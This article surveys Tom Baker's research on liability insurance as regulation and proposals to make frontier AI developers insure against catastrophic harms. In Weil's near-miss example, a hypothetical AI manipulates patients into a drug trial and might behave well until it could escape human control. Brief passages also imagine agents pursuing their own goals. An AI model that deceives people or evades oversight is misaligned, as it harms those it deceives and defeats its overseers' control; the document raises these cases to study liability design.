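# Tom Baker's Insurance Scholarship and Proposals for Frontier AI Liability and Insurance

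## What Tom Baker has found about insurers as regulators

Tom Baker is an American law professor who studies insurance, above all how insurers shape the conduct of the people and firms they cover. Baker teaches at the University of Pennsylvania and was Reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance*, a statement of the field's legal rules that judges and lawyers consult. Writers on AI policy cite Baker because they want to know whether insurance, or legal liability more broadly, could lead to more care by frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some find the work encouraging, while others take warnings from it. Baker's own research concerns older subjects: drivers, doctors, lawyers, gun owners and corporate executives.

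### Liability insurance, moral hazard and deterrence

Liability insurance pays the legal claims that other people bring against the policyholder. A surgeon who buys it pays a yearly premium. If a patient sues over a botched operation, the insurer usually hires the defense lawyer, negotiates with the patient and pays the settlement, up to a maximum called the policy limit. Before selling the policy, the insurer decides whether to cover the surgeon, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting.

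Most of these claims arise under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people recover money from whoever wrongfully injured them. Economists value tort law mainly for deterrence, since someone who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Insurance weakens that incentive because the policyholder no longer bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer now bears the loss, and it can protect its own money by pressing policyholders to behave more safely, much as a regulator would. This idea is called regulation by insurance, and Baker has spent much of his career studying when it holds.

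Whether insurance weakens deterrence also depends on how much the threat of a lawsuit deterred people in the first place. Many people are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the full damages a court might award, so the threat does not fully deter them. Baker (2010), in *Insurance in Sociolegal Research*, reported that injured people rarely sue anyone who has neither insurance nor substantial assets, and that in claims against individuals the policy limit works as a cap on damages. One Florida injury lawyer told Baker that the first thing to look for in a case is a defendant who can pay, ahead of the size of the injury, and added, "I'm a good lawyer, I'll prove liability." A driver with no savings has little to fear from a lawsuit, so compulsory insurance does little to weaken deterrence, and it adds an insurer that does have money to lose. Large corporations are worth suing with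 or without a policy, and Baker describes the effect of insurance on them as subtler.

### Seven things insurers do

*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, a 2013 *UCLA Law Review* article by Baker and Rutgers law professor Rick Swedloff, develops the idea into a scheme of seven activities for comparing kinds of insurance. The scheme grew out of an earlier study of firearms by Baker and Thomas Farrish, which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue had since generalized.

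| Activity | What the insurer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based pricing | Charges more to policyholders who are likelier to cause claims | Car insurers set premiums by accident record, mileage and type of car |
| Underwriting | Examines an applicant's safety practices and passes on advice along the way | A gun club might give up shooting from horseback after learning how underwriters see it |
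| Contract design | Leaves some of the loss with the policyholder through deductibles, limits and exclusions | Lawyers' policies routinely exclude claims over a lawyer's service on another company's board |
| Claims management | Controls the defense and the settlement | Car insurers hire, direct and fire the driver's defense lawyers |
| Loss prevention services | Advises policyholders on avoiding claims | Some medical insurers run courses that count toward doctors' continuing education |
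| Research and education | Studies the causes of harm and teaches the public about them | Car insurers help to fund driver education |
| Engagement with public regulation | Lobbies for safety rules | Car insurers press for auto safety laws at every level of government |

Pricing is the most familiar of these tools, and in theory a good one. An insurer that misjudges a risk finds out when the claims arrive, so premiums are a fairly credible guide to what is dangerous. Underwriting is listed separately because an insurer may believe a precaution helps but not offer a discount for it, perhaps because checking compliance would cost too much.

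An insurer that offers loss prevention advice pays for a covered loss whether its advice was good or useless. A client who loses money on a consultant's recommendation, by contrast, has to prove that the consultant was negligent and that the negligence caused the loss. Baker and Swedloff describe the insurer's advice as bonded, and they think this gives insurers both a reason to offer help and credibility that other advisers lack. Claims management matters partly because insurers learn what goes wrong by handling lawsuits, and they can use what they learn to set prices and give advice.

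Baker and Swedloff think insurers want to lower payouts and raise profits, not necessarily to improve anyone's conduct. They warn against confusing these motives with the effects on policyholders. They also call their own framework thin and describe it as a device for making comparisons.

### From car insurance to lawyers' malpractice

The comparisons produced very uneven results. Car insurance seems to fit the theory best, though most of the regulating happens at the industry level. Insurers price on large amounts of data, and higher premiums appear to reduce the number of teenagers who drive. Baker and Swedloff found little statistical research on whether pricing prevents accidents, but they cite two relevant studies. In one, accident rates fell after the introduction of a system that rewards claim-free drivers and surcharges the rest. In the other, accident rates rose where regulators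 held premiums down. Contract terms have very little effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because crashes hurt them, and they almost never pay an injured person out of their own pockets. Baker and Swedloff found no insurer that tailored safety advice to individual drivers, but they did find heavy investment in safety research, public education and lobbying.

Guns are the opposite case. Homeowners' policies exclude injuries that the policyholder intends, and many now exclude criminal acts as well, so insurers almost never pay the victims of gun violence and have almost nothing to gain by preventing it. When home insurers ask applicants about guns, they want to know whether someone might steal a valuable one. One exception came after the Columbine school shooting, when victims' families collected $1.6 million from the killers' parents through the parents' homeowners'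 insurance. Baker and Swedloff draw the general rule that insurers will not regulate a risk that their contracts exclude. This is probably the idea in the article that applies most readily to other kinds of insurance.

Medical malpractice falls in between. Insurers generally price an individual doctor's policy by specialty and location and ignore the doctor's own record, so a careful surgeon may pay the same as a careless one at the same hospital. They seem to assess hospitals and large group practices more individually, including through inspections, though Baker and Swedloff had only informal reports of this. In politics, the insurers mostly worked to limit liability, for example through caps on damages, and took up patient safety late. Their interest in fewer claims differed from the public's interest in fewer injuries because few injured patients sue. A hospital that prevents many injuries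 may therefore see only a small drop in claims, and money spent on restricting lawsuits can bring a better return.

Baker and Swedloff's real interest was lawyers' professional liability, and they relied mostly on other people's writing about it. Some insurers reportedly look at how a law firm governs itself, including whether it has a general counsel in charge of risk, how it checks for conflicts of interest, and how it controls billing. Others do not. The largest mutual insurer for law firms charged a flat rate per lawyer for a given size of policy, but it had also refused to renew coverage for 20 firms since 1992, which is a blunter form of regulation. Exclusions may steer firms away from risky work that professional rules conditionally permit, such as going into business with a client.

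Insurers' influence over law firms may be limited. Lawyers prize their independence and are good at arguing their way around rules. Partners who bring in the most business may be able to ignore the firm's risk managers, and big firms may already have so much advice that an insurer can add little. The legal ethicist Anthony Alfieri objects to the whole approach because he thinks central risk management teaches lawyers to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility.

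The 2013 article offers a framework for studying whether liability insurance reduces harm, but does not claim that it does. Baker and Swedloff thought there was good reason to believe that insurers *may* have a significant effect on how lawyers practice, but they left open the size and kind of that effect. They also acknowledged that many entries in their comparison of the five fields rested on thin documentation. The article lists mechanisms and sets out a research plan, so it is not evidence that insurers make an industry safer.

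### The insurers that did not monitor

The fifth field in the comparison was shareholder liability, where Baker had already done fieldwork. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders sue a company or its leaders, typically for misleading investors. Baker and Sean Griffith, then a law professor at Fordham, spent several years asking the people who sell, buy and litigate over these policies how the business works. They published the results in three articles and then in a book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010).

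Baker and Griffith used interviews because insurers and companies in the United States do not publish premiums or policy limits. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith 2007) describes the first round of 41 semi-structured interviews, held between late 2004 and early 2006 with 21 underwriters from 14 companies and a smaller number of actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and corporate risk managers. They began with contacts from leaders of the underwriters' professional society and then followed referrals. By the time of the book the total had passed 100, according to The D&O Diary, an industry blog whose author was one of the interviewees. Baker and Griffith conceded that such research cannot prove how common a practice is. Referral sampling is also weak because people tend to recommend people they know, although this matters less in a market where two insurers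 wrote more than half of the primary coverage.

The early findings were fairly encouraging. Underwriters tried to judge how well a company governed itself, and they cared more about its "culture" and "character" than about formal structures. If badly run companies paid higher premiums, liability would still have some deterrent effect despite the insurance.

The rest of the research undermined most of that hope. Premiums were a tiny part of a company's costs, and the gap between what risky and safe companies paid was too small to change their behavior. Insurers gave no discounts for specific precautions. Baker and Griffith (2007) found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* that D&O insurers neither monitored corporate governance during a policy nor managed defense costs once a lawsuit began. One industry veteran told them, with some pride, about drawing up detailed safety recommendations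 and mailing them to a customer, who sent them back and did not want them in the files.

This was puzzling because, in economic theory, insurers have a strong incentive to monitor their customers, and in other lines of insurance they do influence them. Baker and Griffith's favored explanation is that executives choose the policy while shareholders pay for it. Executives get protection from the financial shock of a lawsuit and would rather not have an insurer supervising the company, so insurers compete to sell coverage without supervision. An insurer that did monitor would have to charge customers for a service they did not value.

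The contracts also weakened discipline. D&O policies exclude fraud, but typically only after a court has reached a final judgment that fraud occurred. Nearly all shareholder suits settle before then, so the insurer pays. Some deterrence remains because companies are still exposed to the worst frauds, where possible damages far exceed the policy limits. But Baker and Griffith concluded that in ordinary cases insurance significantly erodes the deterrent effect of shareholder litigation.

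They did not propose abolishing it, but wanted regulators to make companies disclose their insurance details and settlement terms, and bear a share of every loss themselves (coinsurance). The D&O Diary agreed that companies should have some of their own money at risk, but doubted that published premiums would tell investors much, since each policy is negotiated separately and a prudent company may pay more for better cover.

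Later scholars have mostly accepted Baker and Griffith's diagnosis. *Failed Governance* (2018), a scholarly comment on their book, summarizes it as finding that premiums do not vary with risk. Baker and Griffith's claim was slightly weaker, that insurers try to price by risk but do not do it well enough to matter. Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, wrote that all the available evidence still showed D&O insurers failing to act as gatekeepers, but offered a different explanation, that an insurer expecting to keep a customer for years can tolerate bad governance now and recover its losses through later premiums. Miazad (2024), however, drawing partly on interviews with industry experts, reports that D&O insurers are beginning to monitor how companies govern climate risk, and attributes this to the threat climate change poses to the insurance industry's own finances. If that is right, whether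 insurers monitor governance depends on how much they think they stand to lose.

Baker and Swedloff asked why insurers might supervise law firms more closely than public companies, and suggested, among other answers, that partners own their firms. Swedloff's later research is consistent with that answer. In *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance*, a post on that research, Swedloff argues that law firms may be asking for help with prevention because a malpractice claim does damage that insurance can't fully cover. Together with the D&O findings, this suggests that what the policyholder still has to lose matters at least as much as what the insurer does. This is an inference from the two bodies of work, neither of which tested it directly.

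### Deterrence as an empirical question

Baker's latest statement on the subject is a long article in the *Virginia Law Review*. Baker (2026), in *What Is Insurance for Tort Law?*, writes that liability insurance has both advanced and undercut deterrence ever since its invention in the late nineteenth century. (The published article is in volume 112; a review of the draft cites it as volume 111.)

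In a November 2025 review for Jotwell, Cristina Tilley set out the two sides of the deterrence argument. Insurers make more money when they pay fewer claims, so they have a reason to get policyholders to adopt safer practices. But people who will never personally pay a judgment may stop caring about the harm their accidents do to others, although their peers' disapproval may still restrain them. Baker declines to say which effect is generally stronger: "how any of this falls out in practice is an empirical question."

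The earlier research shows why theory alone will not settle the question. Both forces come from the same contract, and theory can predict the direction of each but not its strength. That depends on details such as whether premiums track risk closely enough to notice, what the policy excludes, who buys it, and whether fewer injuries would actually mean fewer claims. Car insurers and D&O insurers have the same basic incentive to reduce their losses, but Baker's research found that they respond to it very differently.

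In the article, Baker is at least as interested in corrective justice as in deterrence. Corrective justice is the principle that a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged, and Baker argues that the right to repair is a pretense for anyone whose injurer has neither insurance nor assets. Insurance helps by providing money to meet the obligation. But it can undermine retribution when it shields a culpable defendant who could well afford to pay.

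The article also addresses how judges should take insurance into account when they shape liability rules. In 2024 the tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey urged courts to do so more openly. Baker partly agrees. He thinks a healthy existing insurance market is a reason to let more victims recover, but that courts should not limit liability because they predict that nobody will be able to insure it. Insurers regularly cover risks they cannot measure well, a theme of Baker's separate work on uncertainty. If insurers cannot reliably forecast what will be insurable, judges are unlikely to do better.

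### Baker and artificial intelligence

As of December 5, 2026, web and news searches found no statement by Baker on frontier AI. The introduction to the *Virginia Law Review* article does not mention AI, and neither does the list of research fields in *Tom Baker, JD*, his profile on the website of Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. Baker has written about automated financial advice and ransomware, but neither subject is the liability of companies that build frontier models.

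Mark Geistfeld of New York University is the Reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The project's page did not list Baker as a participant in April 2026. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that broad strict liability, which makes a business pay for harm it causes without proof of carelessness, could hurt the people it is meant to protect because of limits on what insurers will cover. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Baker's general objection to basing liability rules on forecasts of insurability would seem to count against Geistfeld's approach, but this is an inference, and Baker directed the objection at older case law on defective products.

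## Should frontier AI developers be required to carry insurance?

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI liability, makes the most developed case for requiring frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, an outcome Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Trout first looks for the reason an industry takes too little care, since insurers can only improve on incentives that are already faulty, and then asks whether insurers would correct those incentives.

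Trout has a professional stake in the subject as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in the new AI insurance market. Trout reports finishing the research before joining AIUC and receiving no money from the company for it. Trout also says that start-ups like AIUC have so far covered small and medium-sized product failures. The paper argues that governments have little reason to require that kind of insurance, which makes the conflict less direct than it looks.

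### A worked example

The textbook argument for compulsory insurance starts from judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Suppose a developer that can pay at most $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, and could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $20 million a year. The precaution would reduce expected harm (the probability multiplied by the damage) from $50 million to $25 million a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But it would reduce the developer's own expected payout only from $10 million to $5 million, a saving much smaller than the $20 million it would spend.

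Now suppose the law requires $5 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $50 million without the precaution and $25 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution, the developer saves $25 million in premiums by spending $20 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and insurance makes matters slightly worse by removing even the original $5 million incentive.

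The example also shows why the insurance has to be compulsory. No self-interested firm would choose to pay $25 million or $50 million a year to insure a liability that costs it at most $10 million.

### What insurance could correct

Trout unexpectedly found that the largest AI companies are mostly not judgment-proof, at least for insurable losses. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. A $20 billion judgment could bankrupt smaller start-ups, and in mid-2025 Trout thought the outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money. Both companies have since grown a great deal, which strengthens Trout's finding. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the law made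 the companies hold $20 billion in cash against accidents.

Other pressures matter more in this account. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and work to prevent rare disasters wins them few customers. (Competition already pushes them to fix everyday errors, because customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up.) Safety research is expensive up front, and rivals can copy the results. One company's accident can also damage the whole industry's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against every American operator, including the careful ones. Founders also tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

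Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how far the companies fall short of the right level of care.

Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would do nothing about the race between developers, because each would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. Insurers would also have to set minimum standards, inspect developers, and pay for research themselves. They would have some reason to do so, since they lose money on accidents whichever developer wins the market. The case for insurance therefore depends mainly on what insurers do besides setting premiums.

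### Whether insurers would do the work

In the second step, Trout looks at the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Policy size matters a good deal. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. When policies on a new risk are small, insurers can wait and learn from the claims, but they can't do that when the first claim might be for billions.

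The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews give this some support. They found that insuring against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it, while insuring against rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced them. However, these technologies are familiar, and inspectors know how to tell whether a tank is sound.

Who owns the insurer also matters. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, so the money it saves by preventing accidents goes back to them. According to Trout, nearly all the prominent examples of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals. A single insurer for the whole industry would have the further advantage that no competitor could copy its safety research and then undercut its prices.

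A single insurer could also be a problem under ordinary negligence law. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers every company can limit its losses by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which low standards would not reduce the insurer's losses. The mandate would work best alongside this change in liability law, but would not make the change itself.

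*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) had already proposed that developers alone should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes and near misses, up to a cap, and should have to insure that liability. Trout's main model is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, issues report cards and relies heavily on peer pressure. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing on warnings that the company had ignored.

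The precedent is complicated because American Nuclear Insurers already covered plant operators when Three Mile Island happened, and operators set up the mutual and the institute only afterwards. Trout acknowledges this and takes it as a sign that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers. But the institute passed those warnings to both the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's license. It is therefore hard to say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to the insurers and how much to the regulator.

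### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout compares two ways of writing the law. The worse one applies to many companies and many kinds of harm, requires perhaps $100 million of coverage, and lets insurers exclude disasters. Under that version, insurers would spread their attention thinly, and the biggest companies would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and so aren't independent of the company they are supposed to check.

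The better version of an insurance requirement applies only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophic risks. These include the ones insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It requires at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating, and it bars pure captives, which insure only their own corporate group.

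Nobody sells such a policy now. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the policy limit each year, and that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Trout sees this as an opportunity, because developers would have a strong reason to form a mutual if they could not otherwise meet an insurance requirement. If they did not form one, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market will not take. Premiums would be higher than with a mutual, and Trout expects that the association would do less to prevent harm, though still more than any other kind of insurer.

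Even a $2 billion limit may be too low in some cases. In the worked example, the precaution costs the developer $20 million. Under a policy that paid the first $2 billion, taking it would cut the developer's premium by $10 million and its own exposure by $5 million, which is $5 million less than the precaution costs. The developer would have a financial reason to take it only if the limit were above $3 billion or the insurer made the precaution a condition of cover.

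### Insurers or hired certifiers

A rival plan would have governments license private "independent verification organizations" to certify that developers meet government-set safety goals. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to go easy on the issuers who paid them. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay for the damage if it approves an unsafe developer.

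Supporters of certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products at their manufacturers' expense. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. The laboratory still tests honestly today because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might hurt. Customers have much less reason to complain about an AI system that attacks a stranger's computers.

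Having money at stake may not be enough to make insurers supervise their customers. D&O insurers had plenty at stake, but Baker and Griffith found that they competed for customers by leaving those customers alone. Weil's essay does not discuss D&O insurance, but it accepts that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient, and it calls for compulsory cover, adequate capital and a requirement that developers bear a share of each loss.

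Weil and Trout disagree about extreme risks. Weil would limit the mandate to an "insurable layer" of reasonably likely harms. He doubts that premiums will reflect very improbable catastrophes, because a large enough one would bankrupt the insurer too. They disagree partly because they define catastrophe differently. Trout includes any rare accident costing over $100 million, up to the limit of what insurers can pay, whereas Weil has in mind losses on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil wants continued public oversight for losses that large. He also expects precautions against smaller harms to help with larger ones, because better containment and protection against model theft serve both purposes.

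### The record of cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz had already challenged the general theory in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In Trout's account of their argument, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor with a cheaper policy, so insurers invest too little in prevention. Some underprice risks to win business, and others help customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialist insurers can do better, and Trout builds on that exception.

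Schwarcz has since applied the criticism to AI with Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar at the Fletcher School. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they draw on two decades of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would identify effective defenses and reward companies for adopting them.

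The cyber insurance market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it did not reward companies for better security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which can show whether a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. Because they could not judge security, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, and companies learned that better security would not save them money. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

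Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many insurers used only questionnaires because closer inspection might upset clients. The lawyers insurers supply after a breach sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use that record in court. This may limit liability, but it also deprives insurers of information they need to prevent future breaches.

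Schwarcz and Wolff expect worse with AI because companies can conceal many incidents, the technology changes quickly and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to yield good data. For other risks, they want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports them on one point, reporting that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security controls.

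Trout reads the financial record more favorably. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims across the US cyber market came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, though Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic. The two sides mostly agree that cyber insurers price risk fairly well across the market as a whole but badly for individual customers. Insurers can profit by charging enough, even if their customers are no harder to hack. Abraham and Sharkey cite the $16.6 billion US cyber market as a sign that AI insurance will grow, but Abraham can consistently expect a thriving market and doubt that it will make AI safer.

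### Trout's reply

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, responds to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout concedes that moral hazard is a real danger, that fast-changing technology is hard to price, and that insurers sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety, but thinks the cyber evidence is going out of date. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, get data from cloud providers, and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout gives no figures on whether breaches have fallen as a result. AI systems can also be tested by deliberately attacking them, which is fairly cheap and isn't possible with a nuclear reactor.

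Trout's most interesting argument is that crude premiums can still help. Suppose the insurer in the worked example can't observe how much care a developer takes and charges $50 million regardless. An uninsured developer that expects to pay $10 million in liability would pursue a project that earns $30 million before liability. If it had to pay the premium, it would drop the project, and society would avoid $50 million of expected harm. A project earning $80 million would still go ahead, with no more care than before. Crude pricing can therefore reduce the amount of risky activity, provided premiums rise with the scale of deployment, but it does little to make the remaining activity safer.

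On catastrophes, Trout points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operated. That proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated 1 in 20,000. The comparison is striking, but it is only one case. To deal with legal maneuvering, Trout wants transparency laws and no-fault liability for catastrophes.

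Schwarcz and Wolff describe insurers competing for customers who can leave. Their evidence weighs heavily against a broad mandate, which Trout also rejects, but it is less relevant to a mutual that every frontier developer would in practice have to join. Trout argues that such a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. It is still uncertain whether a handful of fierce rivals would police one another. Nuclear operators did, but they were mostly utilities with their own territories, and they had just been through a major accident.

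### How these writers use Baker

In a 2024 paper, Trout puts Baker and Swedloff among scholars who "tout the virtues" of outsourcing regulation to insurers, and contrasts them with Abraham and Schwarcz, who note the limits. This describes Baker and Swedloff's 2013 article poorly, because they left open how much insurers change behavior. The phrase "outsourcing regulation" comes from Ben-Shahar and Logue.

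Trout's 2025 paper is more accurate. It cites the article as part of the debate over regulation by insurance and as a source for the tools insurers use, which the article describes. It also cites Baker and Griffith's "missing monitor" study as an example of insurers failing to restrain misconduct, which fits their findings. For the success of mutuals, it cites a later article by Baker and Swedloff, *Mutually Assured Protection among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017). *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, cites the 2013 article only as background on mandatory insurance and attributes no conclusion to it.

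Schwarcz and Wolff do not mention Baker in either essay, but their account of cyber insurance closely resembles Baker and Griffith's findings on pricing and supervision in D&O insurance. The comparison is an inference, but it suggests that Baker's fieldwork supports sceptics of a mandate at least as much as it supports advocates.

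## Gabriel Weil's plan to use tort law against catastrophic AI risk

Weil would require developers to insure against reasonably likely harms, but the rest of his plan concerns harms too large for any insurer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could collect compensation. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust its insurance. A developer that worries only about lawsuits can therefore ignore most of the danger.

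Weil would make developers strictly liable, add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a catastrophic risk, and require insurance. He prefers this to relying on safety rules because he thinks nobody, including the developers, yet knows how to make advanced systems safe. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that a company unsure about a system should sometimes wait for better safety tools, and that liability gives it a reason to do so. Weil accepts that regulation has a place, provided it doesn't displace lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil rejects that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

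### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the defendant skipped a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil compares this to an SUV crash, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would likewise ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether the developer should have released the model at all.

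Product liability has a similar weakness. A plaintiff who claims a design is defective usually has to point to a better one, and Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that no better design exists while the technical problem remains unsolved.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the newer of two common tests, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks that training and deploying powerful, poorly understood AI systems should qualify. But Weil and colleagues expect most courts to reject this classification unless some major event pressures them to accept it, because no court has treated software development this way. The older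 test also weighs an activity's value to the community, which favors developers.

The common-usage condition has probably become harder to meet since 2024. Few companies train frontier models, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using AI agents in more of their operations. A court could decide that deploying a frontier model is common even if training one is not.

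Courts could also treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer is liable for torts committed on the job. They would first have to accept that software can commit a tort. Employers are not liable, however, when an employee abandons the job for a private purpose. Weil and colleagues think an AI agent that pursued its own goals would probably fall under that exception, so the rule could fail to apply in the cases that worry Weil most.

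### Punitive damages for near misses

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer that can pay at most $50 billion faces an expected liability of only $500,000 for that catastrophe. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, with $20 million of harm. If a court awarded about $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by about $100 million, making it roughly equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

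Weil's example of such a near miss is an AI system that runs a drug trial. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The drug company never wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same defect might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so Weil would charge the company for that risk as well as for the patients' injuries.

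The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. In the example above, the ratio is 10,000 to 1. If the chance of the smaller accident were below about 0.2%, the necessary award would exceed the developer's entire $50 billion. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Weil suggests that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses prove rare.

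A developer might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger, for instance by training the drug-trial system never to lie to patients while leaving the underlying defect in place. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper. He would make the award depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm would also make the catastrophe less likely. That seems right in principle, but the court would have to estimate this effect as well.

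Weil told AXRP that he expects each side to bring experts on how large the risk was, and that rough estimates are good enough as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that suitable cases may be hard to find and that such an indirect, noisy signal may not make companies more careful. Random errors matter less if companies can predict the average award, but the first few trials would give them little basis for that prediction.

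Existing law is a bigger obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for calculating them from harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks that courts could change the law on both points, but that legislatures are more likely to, because courts could not limit the change to AI.

Legislation would still have to satisfy the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the injury. The punitive damages in the worked example are about 50 times the compensation. At nine times, the award would be $180 million and add only $18 million to the developer's expected liability, less than a fifth of what the plan needs.

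### Why insurance needs liability behind it

Weil would require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment. A company could train or deploy a system only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The requirement is aimed partly at executives who underrate the danger, because they would have to pay the premium even if they dismissed the threat of a lawsuit.

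The amount of insurance available also determines the threshold for punitive damages, which would address the risk of harms above it. Ordinary damages would cover smaller harms. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion, although the paper assumed that harms up to $1 trillion were insurable. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that showed it could buy more coverage.

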